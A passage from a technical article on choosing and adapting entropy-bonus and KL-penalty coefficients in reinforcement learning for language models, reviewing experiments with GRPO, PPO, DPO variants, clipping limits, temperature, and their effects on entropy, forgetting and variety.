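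In earlier tests, the team had compared 0.001 with 0.005, and the larger value was better at preventing entropy collapse and gave higher test scores. If the team had stopped there, it could have reported 0.005 as a tuned constant, but the later sweep showed that this value could ruin a run.

In the Skywork experiments, He and colleagues also ran the same configuration on two mathematics datasets with α = 0.001. Entropy fell steadily on one and rose steadily on the other. Entropy had also fallen in one of Mistral's two Magistral runs and risen in the other, but one of those datasets included code. The Skywork result shows that a value of α may not transfer even between mathematics datasets.

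Part of the reason may be that some datasets are more varied than others. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on subsets of a collection of about 17,000 problems. Entropy generally ended lower when the subset was smaller or its problems were more alike. Accuracy fell much less, and a model trained on 616 problems scored about as well as one trained on the full set.

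It is less clear why entropy explodes instead of settling at a higher level. One possible cause is that groups of responses with identical rewards give no reward gradient, while the entropy bonus still acts on them. As the text gets worse, more groups contain only wrong answers, and the bonus gains relative weight. He and colleagues discarded such groups for this reason, but entropy exploded anyway. The formula above suggests another cause. Once a response contains several errors, one more bad token lowers the reward only slightly, so δ shrinks and an α that was small enough earlier becomes too large.

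A coefficient that works early in training can also fail later. In a GRPO run by Shen with a constant α, entropy was stable at first but fluctuated wildly after about step 200, and performance stopped improving. A sweep of 150-step runs would not have revealed this problem. Shen reports that the ordinary bonus brought minimal gains over plain GRPO, and cites work by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which changing the bonus's weight did not affect accuracy on some mathematics tasks.

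Jin and colleagues saw milder effects when they compared α = −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where the negative value rewards a narrower policy. Higher values reduced entropy collapse and overconfidence, which they measured by comparing the probabilities the model gave to its correct and incorrect responses. Both positive values had the intended effect, whereas 0.001 was enough to make entropy explode in the Skywork sweep.

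### The bonus with a learned reward

When the reward comes from a learned model, text that is unlike ordinary writing may also exploit that model's errors. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* covers more than 40 training runs on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The runs included an entropy bonus in the reward instead of a KL penalty, with coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 divided by the length of the summary. For a 50-token summary, this gives 0.0002 to 0.01 per token, which is close to the range of the Skywork sweep, although the rewards are on different scales.

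At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the policies soon over-optimized the reward model regardless of the entropy coefficient. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well with a coefficient of zero, so the lower learning rate explains the result. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its starting checkpoint at any of the six coefficients, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the same model trained well at 10⁻⁶, twenty times that rate.

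The paper's explanation is that the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference and so pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus grows when the policy gives its own responses lower probability, so drift can increase the bonus. Results from reversing the sign of the bonus, so that it rewards low entropy, partly support this explanation. With a coefficient of 0.05 or 0.1, the smallest model trained stably at 10⁻⁶, and results at 0.05 were comparable to those from a KL penalty. The reversed bonus did not make training stable for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

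Each configuration had only one seed, so chance could explain why the 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one. Chance is a less likely explanation for its failure at all six coefficients. The runs don't support using an entropy bonus in place of a KL penalty in RLHF.

### Clipping limits

PPO's clipping limits affect entropy even when α is zero. The usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one come from setting ε_low and ε_high to 0.2. The upper limit applies to tokens with a positive advantage. A token that starts at probability 0.01 gets no further credit in that batch once it passes 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens but lets common ones keep growing, which lowers entropy. The lower limit applies to tokens with a negative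 advantage and stops the objective from pushing the rare token below 0.008, which preserves some variety and raises entropy.

Park and colleagues tested this by assigning rewards at random, so there was nothing to learn. With both limits at 0.2, entropy still fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In a second test, with real rewards, they copied a model partway through training and gave each copy the same update with different limits switched on. The lower limit raised entropy, but the upper limit reduced it by more than twice as much, which explains why the usual symmetric setting tends to narrow the policy.

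They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 15 combinations of the two limits, setting ε_high to 0.2, 0.25 or 0.3 and ε_low to one of five values from 0.1 to 0.3. The model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts under settings that led to higher entropy, but its average accuracy per attempt had no clear relationship with entropy.

In three repeated runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the upper limit raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%. The standard deviation between runs was about 2.7 points in each case. Average accuracy per attempt hardly changed, at 38.0% with the limit and 38.2% without it.

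Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Setting | Entropy | Accuracy per attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits 0.2, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Both limits 0.2, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| ε_high raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
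| ε_low raised to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| ε_low cut to 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Entropy differs by a factor of more than 30 between the rows, while accuracy per attempt varies by less than 3 points. The model in the second row has almost no entropy left, yet it ties for the best accuracy per attempt and does worse only when it gets many attempts.

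DAPO introduced "clip-higher", which raises ε_high to 0.28 and is now a popular remedy for entropy collapse. Copying this value can go wrong in the same way as copying α. He et al. tried clip-higher in a setup where entropy had collapsed at 0.2. Values of 0.25 and 0.265 slowed the collapse and improved test scores, but at 0.28, at most 0.03 above the best setting, entropy rose sharply and the scores did not improve.

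### How many updates each batch gets

The clipping limits have no effect on the first update of a batch, because the policy hasn't yet changed from the version that wrote the responses. They matter only if the program makes further updates on the same batch. He et al. found that entropy declined gradually with one update per batch but fell to very small values within a few steps with two or four. The runs with more updates per batch also ended with worse test scores.

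The low entropy may have stopped the policy from improving, or the outdated responses may have harmed both entropy and scores. In a further experiment, the team kept four updates per batch and added an entropy bonus with an adaptive coefficient. This prevented the collapse and raised the scores, which suggests that low entropy was at least partly responsible for the earlier result.

Jin and colleagues found that extra updates amplify the clipping limits' effect on entropy. More updates made entropy fall faster when both limits were 0.2 and rise faster when ε_high was 0.28. An α that offsets the decline in the first setup would worsen the rise in the second.

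The reward signal can also raise or lower entropy. When Jin and colleagues removed tokens with negative advantages from training, entropy ended at 0.015, compared with 0.88 when they removed tokens with positive advantages. Rewarding sampled tokens tends to make common tokens more common, because they are sampled most often, while penalizing sampled tokens moves probability to the alternatives. A method that changes the balance between rewards and penalties, as AGPO does, therefore needs its own α. Batch size and group size matter less. He and colleagues saw no significant difference in entropy between batches of 16, 32 and 64 prompts or between groups of 4, 8 and 16 responses when they made one update per batch.

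### Sampling temperature

Changing the temperature also makes the sampled responses more or less varied. Programs divide the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature below 1 favors the tokens that are already likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 0.975 and 0.025 at temperature 0.6, so the less likely token is sampled a quarter as often during training.

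In experiments by He and colleagues, entropy at a temperature of 0.6 either started very low or fell close to zero within about 100 steps. Learning slowed and eventually stopped. An early version of their 32-billion-parameter model did better when trained at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.6. Both runs used an adaptive entropy bonus, so the gap might be larger or smaller with a fixed α or no bonus.

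Measured entropy also depends on temperature. The two-token distribution above has an entropy of 0.33 nats at temperature 1 and 0.12 nats at 0.6, although the model is the same. Entropy figures from two runs are comparable only if both programs compute them at the same temperature.

### The KL penalty as an alternative

In the vocabulary example, a KL penalty gives a very different result from an entropy bonus because it pulls the policy toward the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the five good tokens a combined probability of 99.9% and the other 99,995 tokens 0.1%. With α = 0.01 and no KL penalty, the best policy chooses a bad token 99% of the time. With β = 0.01 and no separate entropy bonus, it does so about seven times in a million.

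The protection depends on the reference. If it gives a good but unusual token almost no probability, the penalty discourages that token as well, which reduces exploration. Still, a small β is a safer way to preserve some variety than an α of the same size, provided the code computes the KL gradient correctly.

### When to leave α at zero

The usual weight for an entropy bonus in language-model training is zero. Shen notes that the common algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO, have no entropy bonus, unlike earlier algorithms for games and robot control.

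The best evidence for a weight of zero comes from runs with one update per batch and a sampling temperature of 1. He et al. trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B this way for 2,700 steps with neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty, and entropy did not collapse prematurely. The model scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, trained with an adaptive entropy bonus, scored 70.2%, 54.6% and 47.6%. The run without a bonus improved more slowly early on than runs with several updates per batch.

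A weight of zero is also reasonable for a short run when only accuracy per attempt matters. The results of Jin and colleagues show that a policy with very little entropy can do well by that measure. A longer run may benefit from a bonus, because a policy that has stopped exploring has little left to learn from. In their runs, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose quickly without a bonus and then leveled off, while a run that held entropy near its starting level eventually reached a higher score.

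In RLHF, the Pythia experiments favor α = 0 together with a KL penalty, as the 2019 test by Ziegler and colleagues did.

Setting α to zero is harder to justify when a model has to train on outdated responses, as in asynchronous training, or when users will sample many answers and keep the best. Training then needs some way to keep entropy up, but a fixed α is rarely the best one. In the Skywork experiments, a modest increase in ε_high and a coefficient that changes during training each worked better. A team that still wants a fixed α should tune it after settling β, the dataset, the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch and the temperature. It should also test the chosen value over a full training run, since a coefficient that works for the first 200 steps can fail soon afterwards.

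## Coefficients that adjust during training

A coefficient that works well in one part of a training run can hinder the next. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a KL coefficient of 0.001, then allowed longer responses and continued from that checkpoint with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the policy drifted back toward the original model until the KL divergence was close to zero, and its AIME 2024 score stopped improving much, so they dropped the penalty. The training program can also adjust a coefficient automatically. The developer sets a target, such as 10 nats of KL per response or 0.2 nats of entropy per token, and the program raises or lowers the coefficient depending on which side of the target the policy is on.

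Several papers present these adjustment rules as a way to avoid tuning. But each rule has its own settings, and few papers compare the result with a well-tuned constant.

### Doubling and halving

The 2017 PPO paper includes an adaptive penalty as an alternative to clipping. After each batch, Schulman and colleagues measure d, the KL divergence between the policy before and after that batch's updates, and compare it with a target:

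$$\beta \leftarrow \begin{cases} 2\beta & \text{if } d > 1.5\,d_{\text{targ}} \\ \beta/2 & \text{if } d < d_{\text{targ}}/1.5 \\ \beta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a target of 0.01 nats, the KL coefficient β stays the same while the measured KL divergence d is between 0.0067 and 0.015. The team chose the factors 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and says the algorithm is not very sensitive to them. The starting value of β hardly matters either, since ten doublings increase it about a thousandfold if it is too small.

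Such large steps work because d resets to zero with every batch. A new β applies to all of the next batch's movement, so the program measures the effect of each change before making another.

### A slower controller for drift from the reference

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to control the total drift from the reference model, which builds up over the whole run. Lambert gives their rule as

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \max\bigl(-0.2,\; \min(0.2,\; D/D^{*} - 1)\bigr).$$

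Here D is the measured KL and $D^{*}$ is the target, so the error e is the relative difference from the target, capped at 20% in either direction. The gain of 0.1 limits each change in β to 2%. Since $1.02^{35} \approx 2$, β needs about 35 updates to double, while PPO's rule can double it in one.

The table applies both rules to the same measurements, with a target of 10 nats and a current β of 0.1.

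| Measured KL (nats) | Next β, PPO's rule | Next β, Ziegler and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.098 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 0.102 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.102 |

The slower rule adjusts β in response to small errors that would not change it under PPO's rule, but it makes the same adjustment at 14 nats as at 20. Slow adjustment is appropriate because the total drift responds slowly to changes in β. If β doubled after every batch in which the total drift was too high, it could grow a thousandfold before the policy had time to move back.

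Slow adjustment causes a problem at the start of a run, when the policy equals the reference and the KL is zero. Because the KL is below its target, the rule lowers β by 2% per update. If the KL takes 100 updates to come within 20% of the target, β will have fallen to 13% of its starting value, and the policy may overshoot. Returning β to its starting value would take another 102 updates at the maximum rate. The same problem occurs whenever a program replaces the reference with the current policy, as DeepSeek's did for R1, because the measured KL drops to zero again.

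Adjusting β during training brings runs with different seeds to about the same final divergence, which a fixed β does not ensure, so the runs are easier to compare.

### The coefficient as a price

Both rules have a common justification in constrained optimization. Suppose a developer wants the highest reward available within a KL budget of κ nats. The standard method replaces the limit with a price β on each nat and looks for the price at which the policy just uses up its budget:

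$$\max_\pi \min_{\beta \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,(\mathrm{KL} - \kappa).$$

The policy takes steps that increase this expression, and β takes steps that decrease it. The step for β, with learning rate η, is

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \beta + \eta\,(\mathrm{KL} - \kappa)\bigr).$$

If the policy's KL divergence exceeds the limit, β increases. At the solution, β equals the rate, per nat, at which expected reward would rise if the limit were raised slightly. In the example from the first section, with three responses and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a limit of 0.12 nats gives β = 1 and a limit of 4.2 nats gives β = 0.2. Choosing the rare response every time produces a divergence of only 4.6 nats, so a limit of 10 never constrains the policy and β falls to zero.

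Soft actor-critic, a robot-control algorithm from 2018, applies the same idea to entropy. Its original version had a fixed weight on the entropy bonus. A later version set a minimum entropy $\bar H$ and learned the weight, which its developers call the temperature, by steps in the direction

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \alpha + \eta\,(\bar H - H)\bigr).$$

The usual entropy target is minus the number of quantities the robot controls, so a robot with six motors gets −6 (the entropy of continuous actions can be negative). This rule of thumb carries over to new robots because it depends only on the number of motors. Language models have no equally simple rule.

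A price that only adds up past errors tends to overshoot. Suppose the budget is 10 nats and successive measurements are 20, 16 and 12. The policy is returning quickly, yet the price goes up each time because the KL is still over budget. A PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, sets the price from three quantities:

$$\beta_t = \max\Bigl(0,\; K_P\,e_t + K_I\sum_{s\le t} e_s + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\Bigr),$$

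where the error $e_t$ is now KL − κ, measured at step t. The sum is the plain price rule. The term with $K_P$ responds to the current error, so it shrinks by 80% as the KL falls from 20 to 12, and the term with $K_D$ responds to the speed of change. Lambert credits Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) with bringing PID controllers to reinforcement learning with constraints. The developer now has three gains to choose as well as the budget.

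### Holding entropy near a target

Every fixed entropy coefficient that He and colleagues tried in their sweep failed, so they adjusted the coefficient during training in response to the entropy. They use a number c, which starts at zero. After each training step, c increases by 0.005 if the entropy is below the target of 0.2 and decreases by 0.005 if it is above. The entropy bonus has weight c while the entropy is at or below the target and is switched off otherwise.

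In the team's sweep, a constant α of 0.005 eventually made entropy explode, and here c reaches that value in a single step. The switch is important because it removes the bonus once entropy passes 0.2, so the policy never trains under such a weight for long. The published formula sets no lower bound on c, although the loss function assumes a coefficient of at least zero. If entropy started above 0.2 and took 100 steps to come down, c would reach −0.5, and the bonus would then reward an even narrower policy.

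AEnt, the method by Shen that computes entropy over only the most probable tokens, has a band in place of a single target. Within the band the coefficient stays the same. Outside it, the coefficient changes in proportion to the distance:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\bigl(\alpha + \eta\max(H_{\text{low}} - H,\,0) - \eta\max(H - H_{\text{high}},\,0),\;\alpha_{\min},\,\alpha_{\max}\bigr).$$

In one of Shen's setups, the band is 0.15 to 0.24 and η is 0.002. If entropy drops to 0.10, α rises by 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 5% of its starting value of 0.002. The limits $\alpha_{\min}$ and $\alpha_{\max}$ stop a sudden swing in entropy from moving α too far.

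A single target in nats doesn't suit every model, because models start from different entropies. A target of 0.2 is a decrease for a model that starts at 0.5 but an increase for one that starts at 0.15. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, found that initial entropy varied greatly with the base model, the dataset and the sampling temperature. Their method, adaptive entropy regularization (AER), therefore sets the target at a fraction τ of the entropy measured in the first training step, normally 0.4. It raises or lowers α by 0.005 per step, as in the Skywork rule, but α can't go below zero and there is no switch to turn the entropy term off above the target. If α has reached 0.1 when entropy passes the target, it takes 20 more steps to fall to zero.

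AER also gives harder prompts a larger bonus. In preliminary tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, raising a fixed coefficient improved accuracy on competition problems but reduced it on school mathematics. The weight for a prompt whose responses are correct with frequency g is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\;\rho - g)}{\rho},$$

with ρ normally 0.2. In a group of eight responses, a prompt with no correct answers gets the full α, one with a single correct answer gets 37.5% of it, and one with two or more gets nothing.

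He and colleagues discarded prompts with only wrong answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave those prompts the largest bonus. Zhang and colleagues got their best average score with ρ = 0, which restricts the bonus to those prompts. Feedback may make this safe by lowering α when entropy gets too high, but neither team tested the other's choice.

### Different weights for different preference pairs

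DPO has no sampled responses from which to measure entropy or drift during training, but a program can still vary β between preference pairs. The effect of doing so is easy to misjudge. Let M be the amount by which training has shifted the policy's log-odds toward the preferred response, relative to the reference. The size of the gradient for the pair is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M).$$

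When M = 0, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the gradient, from 0.05 to 0.10. When M = 50, the same change makes the gradient more than 70 times smaller, because the loss on that pair is now almost zero. A higher β therefore makes the policy learn more from pairs it can't yet rank confidently and less from pairs it can.

β-DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets one β for each batch:

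$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\,\bigl[1 + a\,(\bar M - M_0)\bigr],$$

where $\bar M$ is the batch's average margin, $M_0$ is a running average from earlier batches, and a sets the strength of the response. (The original scales the margins by β₀.) Batches with large margins get a higher β. The reasoning is that a large margin marks a pair whose responses differ so much in quality that there is little to learn from it.

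Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, choose β separately for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the policy would rank the two responses if β were slightly different. Training with a lower β would take the policy further from the reference, so the program imitates it by exaggerating the difference between the two models' raw token scores, f and $f_{\text{ref}}$:

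$$(1+\varepsilon)\,f - \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}.$$

The method imitates a higher β by shrinking the difference between the two models' scores, using −ε in place of ε. If the odds in favor of the preferred response rise as β falls, the pair gets β/(1+ε). If they rise as β rises, it gets β/(1−ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next batch. DPO already computes both sets of scores, so the test needs no additional passes through either model.

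Small adjustments to the β of individual pairs can add up to a schedule for the whole run. With β = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, each adjustment changes a pair's β by about 1%. If half the pairs in every batch moved down, a quarter moved up and a quarter stayed the same, the shared β would fall by 0.24% per batch, and after 400 batches it would be 38% of its starting value.

In tests on a dialogue dataset, ε-DPO tended to raise β for pairs with small margins, the reverse of β-DPO's rule. Lee and colleagues argue that large margins are an unreliable sign of quality and give an example that looks like a labeling mistake. Both methods nevertheless had better reported results than ordinary DPO. If opposite rules both help, the cause may be something they share, such as a change in the average β over the run. Comparing each method with a fixed schedule that has the same average β would test this.

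### Different weights for different tokens

A program can also apply the penalty to only a few tokens. KL-Cov, a method by Cui and colleagues, penalizes the policy for changing tokens where a high probability coincides with a high advantage, because updates on these tokens reduce entropy most. Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline, with a coefficient of 1.0 on 0.2% of tokens, or 20 tokens in a response of 10,000. Spread over every token, that would be a coefficient of 0.002, so reporting only "KL coefficient 1.0" would badly mislead readers.

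KL-Cov raised average accuracy over plain GRPO by about 2 points in those experiments. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether penalizing selected tokens works better than applying a small penalty to every token.

A developer can also weight the penalty by the reference model's confidence, which gives the policy more room to explore where the reference is uncertain. When the reference gives one token a probability of 0.99, choosing a different token is more likely to be an error than when the reference divides its probability among five tokens. The developer then has to decide how quickly the weight should fall as confidence falls.

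### Measured gains over a constant

He and colleagues compared their adaptive bonus only with no bonus, so their results don't show whether adaptation is better than a good constant. The table lists comparisons that include a constant. The PPO scores use the 0-to-1 scale described in the first section. The AER scores are average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, and the ε-DPO scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers.

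| Adaptive scheme | Constant | Score with constant | Score with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's doubling rule, best of three targets | best of four values of β | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| AEnt | same clamped bonus, fixed α | similar | similar |
| AER, feedback only | tuned α, value not stated | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| AER, complete | tuned α, value not stated | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| ε-DPO, Llama-3 8B | β = 0.01 | 40.3% | 46.4% |
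| ε-DPO, Mistral 7B | β = 0.01 | 26.8% | 35.6% |

PPO's adaptive KL penalty scored only slightly higher than a fixed penalty and lower than clipping, which scored 0.82. Schulman and colleagues included the adaptive penalty in the paper as a baseline.

Adapting the coefficient made AEnt's training steadier but left accuracy about the same. With a constant coefficient, entropy exploded partway through training and responses grew longer as the model repeated itself. The adaptive coefficient produced shorter responses, which take less compute to generate. AEnt as a whole beat an ordinary entropy bonus by less than 2 points on average in both of Shen's main setups. Since accuracy was similar with a fixed coefficient, the clamped entropy probably accounts for most of that lead.

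AER has the strongest result for feedback, with a gain of 4.7 points. But giving hard prompts a larger bonus without feedback reached 53.7%, so most of the improvement doesn't require a controller. The feedback-only result may also include the effect of larger bonuses for harder prompts, because its four scores exactly match those of the ρ = 1 run in another of the paper's experiments, and harder prompts still get a larger bonus at ρ = 1. Zhang and colleagues call their constant "tuned" but don't list the values they tried, so readers can't judge how strong a baseline it was.

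The ε-DPO gains are large, though the DPO scores come from another team's report. That team had chosen β = 0.01 through a search. Lee and colleagues started ε-DPO from the same value, then searched over four learning rates and three values of ε. Their method therefore improved on a tuned constant, but it relied on the earlier search for its starting value. In a cleaner test, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, keeping all other shared settings fixed. An automated judge again rated the best ε-DPO model above the best DPO model.

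### A controller trained on 300 pairs

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, reports a much larger advantage. The paper, presented at the AAAI conference, describes DualLoop-DPO, which adjusts β in two ways. A slow loop multiplies a base value by

$$\exp\!\left(0.01 \times \frac{\mathrm{KL} - 0.04}{0.04}\right)$$

at each step, where KL is a smoothed average and 0.04 is the target. A fast loop then multiplies the base value by 1 + 4H for each batch, where H is a measure of the batch's uncertainty. Chai trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 300 preference pairs for 120 steps, with one seed. Two language models judged the answers, and they preferred DualLoop-DPO's to those of a model with a fixed β 86% of the time.

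The fixed β was 0.2, the best and highest of the three values tried (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), so a higher constant might have done better still. The controller could exceed 0.2, since a batch with H = 0.5 would train at 0.3 even at the starting base value of 0.1. The slow loop changes β more gradually. With the KL at twice the target, it raises the base value by 1% per step, or a factor of 3.3 over the whole run. DualLoop-DPO may have outperformed the fixed β because it trained with a larger β on average, and runs at constants of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 would have tested this with little extra compute.

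The win rates are also hard to reconcile. Against the untrained model, the fixed β of 0.2 won 92% of comparisons according to one judge and 84% according to the other, an average of 88%. DualLoop-DPO won 87%. Two models that do equally well against a common opponent would normally split their own comparisons about evenly, but DualLoop-DPO won 86% of its comparisons with the fixed-β model. The 88% average comes from only 50 prompts, but chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The judges may have been responding to a difference in style that mattered only when the two trained models were compared directly. They also disagreed when comparing DualLoop-DPO with β-DPO, where one preferred DualLoop-DPO 91% of the time and the other 64%.

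Chai attributes drift to a high β, because β multiplies the gradient, but its slow loop raises β when the KL is too high. If a high β caused drift, the loop would make it worse. DPO's theory supports the loop, because in that theory a higher β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference. But a higher β also enlarges the gradient during the first steps, so either effect could dominate in 120 steps. A plot of β and the KL over the run would have shown which did. Chai acknowledges that the settings were tuned on the main dataset and not tested at larger scale.

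### Whether a target is easier to choose

Schemes that adjust a coefficient during training replace one number with several, though the usual argument for them is that they remove the need to tune the coefficient.

| Scheme | Settings to choose | Settings varied in published tests |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's rule | target, width of band, step factor, initial β | target (three values) |
| Skywork's rule | target, step | none reported |
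| AEnt | clamping share, two entropy limits, initial α, starting epoch, step, two limits on α | clamping share |
| AER | τ, ρ, step | τ and ρ |
| DualLoop-DPO | KL target, initial β, two gains, smoothing, dead zone, two limits on β | four parts removed one at a time |

AEnt has eight settings to choose, compared with one for an ordinary entropy bonus. Shen changed all eight between the two main setups. The entropy band, for example, was 0.15 to 0.24 in one and 0.35 to 0.62 in the other.

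The best reply to the objection about extra settings is that they need not mean more work if most of them hardly matter and the important one transfers well. There is a sound argument that a KL target does transfer well. If a team doubles its rewards, the right β doubles too, but the same target of 10 nats still applies, and the controller finds the new β automatically. The controller also compensates for differences in how programs scale advantages or average over tokens, which make a copied β unreliable.

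A controller can't compensate for a penalty with the wrong gradient, however. With the k3 estimate in the reward, the penalty can push the policy further from the reference. The controller would respond to the growing KL by raising β, which would push the policy even further away.

The right KL target also depends on the reward model and the task. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the best KL was nearly the same for policies of different sizes but grew with the quality of the reward model. Response length matters too, because a total KL of 10 nats averages 0.1 nats per token over a 100-token summary but 0.001 over a 10,000-token reasoning trace. A KL target should therefore transfer well between codebases and model sizes, but less well between reward models or tasks.

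In their PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues applied each setting to all seven robot tasks, which gives a small direct test of whether a KL target is easier to set than a fixed coefficient β. The average score ranged from 0.68 to 0.74 when the target varied tenfold, and from 0.69 to 0.72 when β varied from 1 to 10. The target was no easier to set, at least on tasks whose rewards suited a common β.

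The evidence for adjusting the entropy coefficient is more encouraging. When Zhang and colleagues varied τ from 0.2 to 1.0, average accuracy stayed between 54.1% and 55.4%, so a rough choice of τ is good enough. With τ and ρ still at their defaults, they then trained two models on a different mathematics dataset. AER stayed ahead of clip-higher throughout and matched or beat plain GRPO by the end. It also outperformed both methods on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and, on most measures, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These results support setting the target relative to the starting entropy, at least within mathematics. They would be more convincing if the team had also tried their tuned constant coefficient on the new dataset to see whether it failed there.

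### Why many codebases use a constant again

Lambert describes a return to small fixed values of β, as in open-instruct, or to no KL term at all. The most obvious reason is the move to rewards that a program can check, which make the penalty less necessary.

Drift can also level off without a controller. In a public run that Lambert presents as healthy, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained with β = 0 on about a million sampled responses. Its reward climbed while its KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. A controller would have had no useful effect with a higher KL target, and with a lower one it would have constrained the policy just to meet the target.

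A fixed coefficient is also easier to debug. Developers watch the KL during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, and a controller that raises β in response can hide that symptom for a while. The controller also changes the objective from step to step, so two runs with the same settings may have trained under different penalties, and comparing them requires the full record of β.

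A target for the KL from the original checkpoint does not address the mismatch between the model that generates text and the one being updated, which is now the more pressing problem in training with tools. Lambert points to methods that act on individual tokens instead. One of them, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (2026), ignores a token's gradient when the difference between its probabilities under the two models is too large, whereas PPO uses their ratio. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003, the change is negligible, but the ratio is 3, far outside PPO's usual band. A drop from 0.95 to 0.80 stays inside the band even though the token has lost 15 percentage points. The threshold for the difference is still a constant that someone has to choose.

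## Effects of the coefficient that the reward does not show

People who test a coefficient informally usually watch the reward curve and read a few samples. Two runs can look alike on both even though one model has lost earlier skills, stopped giving some of the correct answers it used to give, or begun to get its reward from rare responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model.

### Forgetting

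Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained dozens of models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier abilities than the supervised ones.

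Their explanation is that many policies can solve the same task, and some are much closer to the starting model than others. Suppose any even number counts as correct, and the model starts by answering 4 in 60% of cases, 2 in 10% and an odd number in 30%. Scaling up both even answers in proportion gives 86% and 14%, and this policy is log(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats from the starting model. Always answering 2 is just as accurate but 2.3 nats away. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already gives, so it tends towards the nearer policy, while supervised fine-tuning may train the model towards the distant one if its examples do the same.

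The best-known number from this work is an R² of 0.96 between forgetting and KL drift, and it comes from a much smaller experiment. The team trained a three-layer network on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even digit. A quadratic function of the KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing. For the language models the figure was 71%, and the team attributes the lower value to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. Lambert quotes the 0.96 in his lecture without mentioning the small network, so his readers could easily mistake it for a result about language models.

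The R² of 0.96 is for KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse of the order used in the usual penalty. The usual order gave an R² of 0.93 in the small network, while measures of change in the network's weights reached at most 0.58. In another test, the team trained the network on supervised labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to its starting point. It forgot even less than the network trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that how far the network drifts matters more for forgetting than the algorithm does.

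None of the reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty, so the experiments never varied β. A larger β reduces drift, so it should also reduce forgetting, but this is an inference, and earlier results cast doubt on it. In the InstructGPT sweep, even β = 2 did not restore reading-comprehension scores. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty with the lower KL(π_ref‖π) gave worse results on science questions outside the training domain. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they can't explain why drift on a new task damages old skills and don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

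### Loss of variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often asks for a policy with little variety, so better optimization can't fix the problem. Their argument starts from the best policy for a given β. Dividing its formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

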